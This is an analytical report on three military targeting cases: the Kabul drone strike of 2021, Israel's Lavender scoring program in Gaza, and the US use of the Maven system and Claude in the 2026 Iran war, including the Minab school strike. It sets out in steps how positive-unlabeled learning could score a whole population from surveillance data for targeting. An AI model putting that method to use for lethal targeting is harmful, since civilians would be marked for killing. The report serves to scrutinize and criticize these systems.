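The military's first investigation took about a week and a half. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes the 66 partly redacted pages that the Times obtained by suing. According to these pages, analysts took a package for explosives because of its "careful handling and size," and one described five men "gingerly" loading a box. The passengers told the Times that the trunk held only the water containers, and people also handle heavy containers of water with care.

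The analysts called the car's route "erratic" and thought the driver was avoiding security cameras, as ISIS-K told its members to do. Dropping off three colleagues at three places would produce a route like that. The camera at NEI's office had filmed Ahmadi filling the containers with a hose.

Some of the drone footage suggested that the driver was not an ISIS-K bomber. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and at the police station, which the Taliban controlled. ISIS-K and the Taliban were enemies, so an ISIS-K bomber would have had good reason to avoid both places.

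The strongest evidence in Ahmadi's favor was that he spent much of the day at the office of an American aid group. PlanetRisk had stopped suspecting the aid worker in Syria once it saw where the phone had been. The analysts in Kabul had the same kind of evidence on their screens but could not recognize it, because nobody had told them whose office it was. The officers running the strike did not know either.

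### The decision to fire

One person told the investigators that by the time Ahmadi reached his home, new intelligence indicated that ISIS-K had postponed its attack until the next day. The strike team worried that it would lose the car. It thought the courtyard walls would shield people in the street, and it set the missile to explode inside the vehicle, but neither precaution protected the people in the courtyard.

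The drone operator scanned the courtyard quickly and saw one man, Naser, a former US military contractor. The team took him for a conspirator. One official told investigators that the people moving there were probably part of the plot, largely because someone shut the gate immediately and someone was running in the courtyard. Relatives said the household's children had come out, excited, to meet the car, so the person running may have been a child.

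Said found that the drone's video showed a child two minutes before launch, but CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that nobody noticed at the time. He later told the Times that two children were visible nine seconds before launch. Khan confirmed that a CIA drone following the same car had also observed children moments before impact. The warning did not reach the strike team in time.

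The team acted under self-defense rules, which required "reasonable certainty" that it had the right target and would not harm civilians. Many other American strikes required "near certainty." McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true if eight hours was enough time to watch a car closely but not to learn its driver's routine. At least one of the passengers commuted with Ahmadi regularly, so a week of surveillance would probably have shown the same men going to the same office.

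### Five signs or one

McKenzie said that over such a day "you begin to build probabilities," and he attributed the decision to the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, the car's position and its nearness to the airport. Each piece of evidence strengthens a case only to the extent that it adds new information.

Suppose that analysts start with a 1% chance that a certain car belongs to an attacker, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then notice five signs, such as a bag, some jugs, a careful loading, a winding route and a man who shuts a gate. Each sign fits an attacker three times better than a civilian, meaning that it has a likelihood ratio of 3. (All the numbers are invented.) If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

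3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds become 243 to 99, a probability of 71%.

Now suppose the first sign convinces the analysts, and from then on they see whatever the driver does as suspicious. They would find the other four signs in a civilian as easily as in an attacker, so each of the four has a ratio of 1. Only the first sign changes the odds, which become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

Most analysts would fall between these extremes. An analyst with no prior suspicion might find the loading suspicious for 60% of attackers and 20% of civilians, a ratio of 3. An analyst who already suspects the driver might find it suspicious for 95% of attackers and 80% of civilians. The second analyst misses fewer attackers, but the ratio falls to about 1.2. If one sign has a ratio of 3 and four have ratios of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 6, which gives a 6% probability that the driver is an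 attacker.

In all three versions the analysts note the same five signs, and they will report 71% each time if they treat the signs as independent. Leaving out evidence in the driver's favor inflates the figure further. If the signs were independent, but the driver had also done two things that civilians do three times as often as attackers, such as stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, the combined ratio would be 243 / 9 = 27 and the probability 21%.

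The first sign in Kabul was the car's stop at the compound. It was worth much more than a ratio of 3 if the analysts had the right building, but very little otherwise. If the same people had watched for another eight hours, they would have seen more signs but still not known whether the building was the right one. An analyst who did not know why the drone was following the car could have provided evidence that was closer to independent. Said proposed a related remedy, red-teaming, in which colleagues argue against the team's conclusion.

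### How the error came out

Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame concluded that the missile had killed three children, and an officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan. In public, U.S. Central Command (2021) announced it was "confident we successfully hit the target." It then said it had "no indications" of civilian deaths. A few hours later, it said further explosions might have caused some. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous."

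The officers' main proof was a fireball larger than the missile alone should have made, which they attributed to explosives in the car. The fireball was some evidence of a bomb, but a missile that hits a car beside a family's house can also ignite other things. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car. Times reporters who visited the site found no collapsed walls and only one dent in the gate. Just Security asks whether the military has mistaken exploding gas tanks for bombs in other strikes.

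The Times published its investigation on September 10. A week later McKenzie conceded that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians and that Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. Kabul was full of journalists, and NEI's cameras had recorded much of the day. In The Intercept, the political scientist Micah Zenko contrasted this with the lack of documentary evidence for some 350 to 400 similar strikes in Pakistan. He said the military changed its account of the Kabul strike only because outsiders had investigated it more thoroughly than the military had.

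This strike alone cannot show how often such strikes are mistaken, since reporters investigated it partly because something had gone wrong. McKenzie also cited a success, a drone strike two days earlier in Nangarhar province that he said had killed an important attack planner. When a reporter asked whether the Pentagon would review that strike too, its spokesman, John Kirby, said no. The Nangarhar strike may well have been accurate, but the public evidence is an official assurance like those officers first gave about Kabul.

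### The inspector general's findings

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the mistake to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias (the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs). It finds no violation of law, including the law of war, based on what the team knew and sincerely believed at the time, but acknowledges that the team was wrong about both the car and who was nearby.

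Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians. His full report is secret, and so is the DOD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). The summary of Said's report contains no example of the bias it describes, so the pages Khan obtained are the best public evidence of how that bias worked.

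Said asked people to remember the pressure on the team. He told reporters that he had spent weeks on data that the team had to absorb and act on within hours, according to Vergun, in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one. The Just Security article, by a former official who had watched many hours of drone footage, accepts his point about pressure but disputes his warning. The team was using methods that the military had refined over many years, so the failure of those methods in a single day raises doubts about them. The haste was unusual, but it was not unusual to have a tip about a common car or for analysts to judge a man by his associates.

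In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved recommendations that included no punishment, New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) reported. In remarks carried by Good Morning America, Kirby called the strike a breakdown in process and denied that negligence, misconduct or poor leadership had caused it. Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented victims' families, told Khan that the personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality." Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA said in its *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) that "mistakes were made" was an insufficient answer.

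Kirby's explanation is plausible for the analysts, who had a bad address and little time. It is less convincing as a reason to hold nobody responsible, because senior officers choose the process. Zenko said investigators had made the same recommendations many times after earlier mistakes.

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan to prevent civilian deaths that included training on cognitive bias and new teams to assess civilian harm. When Khan wrote in January 2023, the Pentagon was still working out the policy. McKenzie had said in 2021 that the military was considering payments to the victims' families, but none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received money from the US government.

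## Lavender: scoring the people of Gaza

A program named Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants, and officers treated people with high scores as targets for bombing. Israeli intelligence officers have said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a man, while the analysts in Kabul watched one man for eight hours before killing him by mistake. The Israeli officers could work that fast because Lavender had already picked out the targets.

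Nearly everything the public knows about the program comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. All six are anonymous, they disagree on some details, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

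### A list of people nobody had tracked

In earlier wars the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was prepared to kill at home even with their families nearby. Intelligence staff manually cross-checked the evidence that each man was a commander and found out where he lived and when he was home. The officers told Abraham that after October 7 the army extended the category to every member of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whatever their rank.

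The army did not know who most of these people were. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. explained that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. Staff could not have built tens of thousands of cases by hand in a few weeks, and their superiors wanted targets quickly. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10 the army said it had attacked 15,000. That figure includes buildings, which another program, the Gospel, proposed, so it does not show how many targets came from Lavender.

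### The signs

Lavender drew on Israel's mass surveillance of Gaza. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists phone locations, call records, video footage, payments and family ties among the data available to Israel. Neither Rehak nor Abraham mentions advertising data, but Lavender shares a method with advertising, lookalike scoring, which the NSA had tried on Pakistani phones.

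The army has not published the signs that raised a person's score. The best guide is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book on how to build a "target machine" much like Lavender. Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, wrote it under his initials. His examples of signs include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People would choose the first signs, and the software would later find others itself, out of hundreds or thousands.

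Some of these signs lose their value once a war begins. In an invented example, if 30% of militants and 3% of other people change phones within a few months in peacetime, the likelihood ratio is 10. If bombing and power cuts raise those figures to 60% and 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the sign is almost worthless. An officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A change of address is an even weaker sign, because on October 13 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. It is not known whether the army's data scientists retrained Lavender to allow for this.

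### Learning from known members and unlabeled people

Unit 8200 had publicly described such a system before the war. At Tel Aviv University's AI Week in February 2023, the head of its AI center, whom the organizers introduced only as "Col. Yoav," spoke about software that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the army has already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The unit had first used it in Gaza in May 2021, to identify Hamas missile squad commanders.

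Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the lecture and identified the technique as positive-unlabeled learning. It believes the colonel was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. In positive-unlabeled learning, the program learns from two kinds of examples. The positive examples are people whom the army is confident belong to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabeled, meaning nobody has established whether they belong.

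An ordinary classifier would treat the unlabeled people as outsiders, as Yahoo's advertising system treats its random sample of users. That is a mistake when the unlabeled crowd contains the very people the search is for. A standard form of positive-unlabeled learning corrects for it in these steps:

1. Staff compile a list of known members and turn each person's records into features, such as whom they call and how often they move. They do the same for the whole population.
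2. The program learns to tell people on the list from people who are not. For each combination of features, it estimates the probability that such a person is on the list.
3. Staff estimate what share of all members the list contains. They can do this by holding back some known members during training and averaging the probabilities the program then gives them.
4. The program divides the first number by the second:

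probability of membership = probability of being on the list ÷ share of members on the list

If the list contains a quarter of all members, and 20% of the people who behave in a certain way are on it, then 20% / 25% = 80% of the people who behave that way are members. Three-quarters of those members are not on the list. A program can turn the result into a score from 1 to 100, rank the population and mark everyone above a threshold. Lavender also scored people from 1 to 100, but we don't know whether its designers used this exact correction, so a score of 80 did not necessarily mean an 80% chance of membership.

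The division works only if the people on the list are a random sample of all members, which they probably weren't in Gaza. If Israel had mostly tracked commanders, the program learned what commanders do. A junior fighter who stayed home and rarely called anyone might then score low, and someone who spoke to commanders every day, such as a relative, might score high.

The list also contained people who arguably did not belong on it. An officer who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defense workers, who rescue people from bombed buildings. Mislabeling someone in the training data can do more harm than wrongly adding one person to a target list, because the program then searches the whole population for similar people. For example, rescue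 workers' phones would be busy after every air strike, and fighters' phones might be too, so the program could confuse the two groups.

Staff can test the scores by investigating some of the people who receive high ones, and the officers say the army ran such a test. Human Rights Watch is therefore too harsh on the mathematics when it concludes that the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because most of the data is unconfirmed.

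### What the 90% sample measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was correct in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the reasons for each choice or the raw intelligence behind it.

The staff individually checked a sample drawn only from people the program had marked, so their 90% figure measures precision. Their check was a better test than the NSA's count of phones already under surveillance.

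The main weakness of the 90% accuracy figure is what the staff counted as correct. Abraham reports that they checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also governed Gaza, and it had members and employees who never fought. Under the law of armed conflict, a police clerk or a rescue worker is normally a civilian, even if Hamas pays the salary. B., however, described the remaining 10% as people who were not in the military wing. If the staff counted any affiliation with Hamas as correct, rather than only membership in the military wing, then fewer than 90% of the marked people were in the military wing. For example, if one in ten of the people they counted as correct held a civilian job, precision would be 81%, and a list of 37,000 would contain about 7,000 people who were not fighters instead of 3,700.

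Another officer found it unclear who counted as an operative, whichever test the staff used. He asked whether the term covered people who helped Hamas without a salary, or people who had left the group.

The sample was also fairly small. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 93% (95% confidence interval). For 37,000 people, that means between about 2,600 and 5,100 errors. The checkers may also have relied on the same intercepted calls and contacts that had produced the score, which would have made them tend to agree with it. It is unclear from the officers' accounts whether they had any other evidence.

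The people whom Lavender marked in error, according to the officers, included:

- police officers and civil defense workers, whose communications resembled those of militants
- relatives of militants
- people with the same name and nickname as a militant
- people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man." The checkers may not have counted these as errors. If they looked up the Hamas member by name, they would correctly have found that he belonged to Hamas, even though the army was tracking whoever now carried his phone. In that case, some of the most common mistakes were not included in the 10%.

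### From 90% back to a false-positive rate

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, a number B. called the peak. If 90% of them were correctly marked, 33,300 belonged to the armed groups and 3,700 did not. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so at that accuracy the program wrongly marked roughly 0.16% of the people outside the armed groups, or one in 600.

The rate looks tiny partly because the 2.3 million people include women and children, whom Lavender was unlikely to mark. If Gaza had 600,000 men of fighting age (a rough assumption) and all the errors fell on them, the program would have wrongly marked about 0.7% of the men who were not militants, or one in 150.

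Calculating Lavender's recall requires an estimate of how many members the two groups had. An Israeli intelligence database from May 2025 lists 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the groups' military wings, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. If the total was similar in late 2023, Lavender found 33,300 of 47,653, or about 70%.

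The program could be right so often with a method that relies on resemblance because its likelihood ratio would be 70% / 0.16%, or about 425, and roughly one person in 48 was a member. At that base rate, false alarms do not outnumber correct marks.

The officers said the threshold varied. "In a day without targets," B. told Abraham, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

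The army has not published the distribution of Lavender's scores, but a simple model shows how errors grow when officers lower the threshold. It assumes that members' and outsiders' scores follow bell curves of the same width, set far enough apart to reproduce the reported result of 37,000 people marked, 90% of them correctly. The other rows are calculated from the model.

| Threshold | People marked | Members | Outsiders | Precision |
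|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 23,600 | 23,100 | 500 | 98% |
| As reported | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Lower | 53,600 | 39,600 | 14,000 | 74% |
| Much lower | 95,500 | 44,200 | 51,200 | 46% |

Lowering the threshold from the reported level to the next one adds 16,600 people, of whom about 10,300, or 62%, are outsiders. In this model, 90% of the people on the list at the reported threshold are members, but a man whose score just reaches that threshold has a 58% chance of being one. An officer who knows only the 90% figure will overestimate the chance that such a man is a member.

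The real curves surely differ from these, but B.'s description fits the pattern. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to bring up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers." He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they did not really endanger soldiers.

If the staff drew their sample when the threshold was higher than at the peak, the estimate of 3,700 errors is too low. The officers did not say what the threshold was at either time.

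### Twenty seconds

The officers said that before a strike on a junior militant, they only had to confirm that the person was a man. Neither armed group has women in its military wing, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the program had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

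If the militant's phone had passed to his wife, the officer would hear a woman and stop, but the check would not catch the error if the phone had passed to his son or brother. A policeman or rescue worker marked by mistake would also pass. The officers said that even some minors were marked, and a teenager's voice may not have stopped a strike either.

Two officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept some mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. An army with large intelligence units could have managed the longer review, especially since it struck far fewer than 37,000 of these people, so the defense amounts to a judgment that the analysts' time was better used on other work.

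B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The machine "did it coldly," he said. His worry about grieving officers is reasonable, and an impartial score could protect people from them. But people still decided whom to put in the training data, where to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike could kill, and he said they were under pressure when they made those decisions.

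### The army's account

The Israeli military denies using Lavender in this way. It said it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or predicting who is one, according to The Washington Times (2024). It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack," a statement that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents alongside the officers' accounts. The military's rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. It has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

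Much of the army's account is compatible with the officers' testimony. The officers described an unconfirmed list of marked people and agreed that a human approved each strike. Woodcock, an international lawyer, also places Lavender at an early stage of the kill chain, and the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend the army's procedures, call such tools a very preliminary part of targeting. The army and the officers disagree about what came next. The army's rules may have required an independent examination that officers skipped under pressure to produce targets. If so, both accounts are truthful, because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing how the system was used.

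The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Unit 8200's AI chief said in 2023 that his system found dangerous people by their similarity to known ones, and his slides, which Abraham obtained, showed it rating Palestinians by their similarity to militants. In November 2023 the army also acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace," according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. The army might mean that its software scores people and a human makes the prediction, but that is a narrow distinction.

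Human Rights Watch does not fully accept either account. It found that the tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person makes each decision to attack, but it warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. It could not document when or where the army used the tools, or what other intelligence analysts combined them with. That leaves the six officers as the only public witnesses to how much checking took place. Their testimony is detailed, and some of it is against their own interest, since several described approving strikes that killed families. But they may not have seen how other units worked.

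The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. Abraham's report, citing the officers in general, dates the approval to use Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. An officer identified as E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs (the AI Incident Database reproduces this passage). Another said that everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. These accounts cannot all be right, and the number of people who died because of a Lavender score depends heavily on which one is.

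### "Where's Daddy?"

Israel's surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, so the army mostly attacked junior militants at home, usually at night. To find people on the list, officers entered them into tracking programs, one of which they called "Where's Daddy?" It followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. An officer then marked the house for bombing.

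Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative. In retrospect, the decision seemed serious to him.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function, but did not confirm the other technical details. Human Rights Watch also judged phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Even if the location were exact, an alert that a militant's phone had reached his family's house would do little to show that he was carrying it. If he did not have the phone, the people most likely to have it would be his wife, sons and brothers, who also go home to that house. The officers said that in some cases a bomb destroyed a house when the target was not inside.

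The army also decided how many civilians it could kill along with each junior militant. One officer said the limit was 20, and another said 15. B. said that there was hardly any counting in the first week, that the limit then dropped from 15 to five, and that the army later raised it again. The limit of five had made attacks difficult, he said, because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The officers said that in the past the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. General Peter Gersten, who helped direct the American campaign against ISIS, said in 2021 that the limit for his forces was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

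Attacks on homes killed civilians even when Lavender was right. One officer gave the typical calculation as one Hamas member plus ten other people in the house, most of them women and children. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, killing the target and everyone else inside. If all 100 targets are Hamas members, 1,000 of the 1,100 dead are civilians, or 91%. If only 90 are members, 1,010 are civilians, or 92%. If the army still bombed 100 houses, a perfect version of Lavender would therefore save only ten civilians. If the army instead left the ten wrongly marked men's homes alone, 110 civilians would be spared, but the other 900 would still die because the army chose to attack correctly identified men at home.

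The choice of weapon added to the toll. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones, and that a strike therefore usually brought down the whole house. UN figures cited by Abraham fit this account. More than half of those killed in the war's first month, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families. But the army also struck homes for other reasons, so it is unclear from the figures how many of those families died because Lavender had marked a relative.

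Bombing a militant at home is not illegal in itself, but Human Rights Watch says the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of that attack. The army says it makes this assessment individually for each target. A fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant, regardless of importance, would not be an individual assessment, so the two accounts conflict.

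### A million calls an hour

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure it could keep millions of calls a day from much of the population, typically for about a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. The unit's staff described the goal as "a million calls an hour."

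*Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (Arab News, 2025) cites sources in the unit who said that analysts had used the calls to find bombing targets in Gaza, and sometimes to justify a killing or an arrest afterward. *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (Globes, 2025) reports that Microsoft had earlier found no evidence that its products had harmed anyone, and that a senior Microsoft official said the company had told Israel not to use its technology to choose targets. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some services for an Israeli military unit (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

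None of these reports connects the stored calls to Lavender's scores, but they make one part of the officers' account more plausible. Positive-unlabeled learning needs records on ordinary people as well as suspects, and Unit 8200 had set out to collect them. The archive could also have made mistakes easier to catch. An analyst who listened to a marked man's calls for ten minutes might have learned that he drove an ambulance. But an analyst who wants to find a link to Hamas after someone in Gaza is dead will often find one in a month of their calls, whoever they were, for the same reason that long lists of indicators produce false alerts.

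### Counting the dead by name

The intelligence database from May 2025 also contains the army's own count of militants killed, with 7,330 listed as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted 53,000 dead, so if its total includes all the militants, about 83% of the dead were civilians. Counting only the militants listed as certainly dead raises the figure to 86%.

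Israeli leaders had given much higher numbers of dead militants, and the retiring chief of staff claimed 20,000 in January 2025. Intelligence sources traced such figures partly to an older tally by the army's Southern Command, which relied on field commanders' own reports of whom they had killed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," one source said. US officials reportedly counted the dead in Pakistan in much the same way. The newer database has a name for every entry and a piece of intelligence supporting each confirmed death.

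The database may undercount because it leaves out fighters the army could not identify, people who fought without belonging to either group, and Hamas politicians, whom Israel also regards as targets. The ministry's total is probably too low as well, which would push the civilian share back up. The army did not dispute the figures at first. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

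The 83% civilian share covers every kind of attack over 19 months, including ground combat and strikes on buildings, so it is not an error rate for Lavender. But it allows a rough estimate of how many civilians died because the program marked the wrong man. Suppose all 8,900 dead militants died because Lavender marked them, and 90% of the marked people the army killed were correctly marked. The army would then also have killed about 990 wrongly marked men, roughly 2% of the 44,100 civilian dead. The figure would be higher if it included their families, if precision was lower, or if the phones had changed hands. It would be lower if, as is likely, many of the militants died in ground fighting or in strikes unrelated to Lavender.

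In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, in which 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, speak about their part in the war. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer recalls hundreds of cases in which he heard a family going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying, before he gave clearance to bomb. The directors say that in many cases the intended target was not there. The Israeli army rejected the testimonies, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026).

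Twenty-four witnesses are better evidence than six, but not all 24 are new. Abraham and Szor had used some of the interviews in their earlier reporting, so the six officers who described Lavender may be among the 24. The army could test the officers' account without witnesses. It has a database of named militants, and if it kept Lavender's lists, it could compare the two and count how many of the men it bombed at home were in neither.

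## Target selection in the Iran war of 2026

Unlike Lavender, which scored people, the software that the United States relied on when it attacked Iran in 2026 mostly handled places, such as naval bases, missile launchers and depots. Analysts had listed many of them years earlier. On February 28, the first morning of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was on a target list because its building had once been part of a naval base, and the entry was out of date. No known evidence connects the strike with advertising data or behavioral scoring.

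### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. Google worked on it until employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built the wider system that the armed forces now use, the Maven Smart System. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on a single map. It is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

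*AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026), a Guardian essay, describes how an officer uses the targeting system. Image-recognition software marks a possible target on the map. The officer turns the mark into a formal detection with three clicks, and the detection joins a queue and moves through a column for each stage of review. The system then offers ranked ways of attacking the target, each pairing an aircraft or missile with a weapon. The officer picks one, and the system sends the package to a superior for approval or, for some users, straight on to be carried out.

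Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated similar steps at a Palantir event in March 2026. He said staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, said that month that AI tools sifted data in seconds but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. That assurance does not establish how much checking people did before deciding. In Gaza, Israeli officers also made the final decision, after spending 20 seconds on each man.

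Baker dates the addition of language models to 2024, years after the core system was working, and describes them as a way to search and summarize intelligence reports. The model in use was Anthropic's Claude. The day before the war, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, but the military kept using it during the phase-out. The Washington Post (2026) reported that Maven and Claude processed vast amounts of data for the campaign. An earlier Post article said they suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Baker and the Post may be describing the same use, since an officer who asks a language model which sites in a set of reports matter most gets both a summary and a target list.

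Like a shopping site's recommender, Maven shows a user a short ranked list and makes the next step easy. Users of either are unlikely to consider an option that isn't on the list. The two rankings use different inputs, however. Choosing a weapon for a target depends on logistical factors such as distance, what is available and how strong the building is. Maven's image recognition does work by resemblance, since engineers train it on labeled pictures, but it compares the shapes of vehicles and launchers, not people's routines.

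The larger difference is in what the military was looking for. Most sites on a list of Iranian bases are Iranian bases, because somebody identified them one at a time. The main problem with such a list is therefore the few sites that are no longer bases, rather than the low base rate that ruined SKYNET's precision.

Maven also makes recognition errors. Its software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times took these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the software may have improved since. The figures have little to do with Minab, because the building was already in a database and nobody needed software to recognize it.

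### The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school

The school taught boys on the lower floor and girls on the upper one. Saturday is a working day in Iran, and classes had started before the first bombs fell on Tehran. At about 11:00 the staff decided to close and began phoning parents, many of whom could not get there in time. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, and Sky News reconstructed the attack and found that nine strikes hit the area within about 90 seconds, starting at about 11:22. The school was the fourth building hit. Weapons specialists identified the missile in a video of the attack as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.

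Early death tolls ranged from about 165 to 180, and The Intercept (2026) reported 175 or more. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. This count contradicts many articles, including Baker's, that described the dead as mostly girls. Airwars published the names and ages of the dead, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Associated Press contrasted this record with the Pentagon's silence.

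Iranian news outlets began reporting a strike on a girls' school at 1:47 p.m., and missiles hit the area again at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed the target in between. Forty minutes is little time for a report in Persian to reach a targeting staff on the first day of a war, but some of the analysts in Kabul had less time than that to notice the children.

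### How a school came to be on the list

Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) uses satellite images to show that the school building was walled off from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy compound between October 2013 and October 2016. In the 2013 image, the building stood inside the compound, which had guard posts along its walls. By October 2016, new walls separated two buildings from the rest, three new gates gave access to them, and two of the guard posts were gone. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school. Amnesty could not determine when the building became a school.

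Anyone could also have found the school online. It had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied, people briefed on the military's investigation told The New York Times (2026). One official told The Intercept that the military had mistaken the school for part of the neighboring base. Two people told The Washington Post that intelligence had labeled the building as a factory or an arms depot. The accounts differ on the label, but in each one someone had classified the building as military and nobody had successfully changed that.

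According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that a note identified the site as a school, but planners missed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps its records of foreign military sites in an old database called MIDB, and its move to a successor, MARS, was running late. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the two databases, the agency did not address them directly and instead said its analysts' work was thorough.

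In July, CNN's sources described a more serious failure. Three of them said the military's target-development software contained warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed checking again, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to Common Dreams, two of the sources said commanders did not want to delay their target lists at the start of the war.

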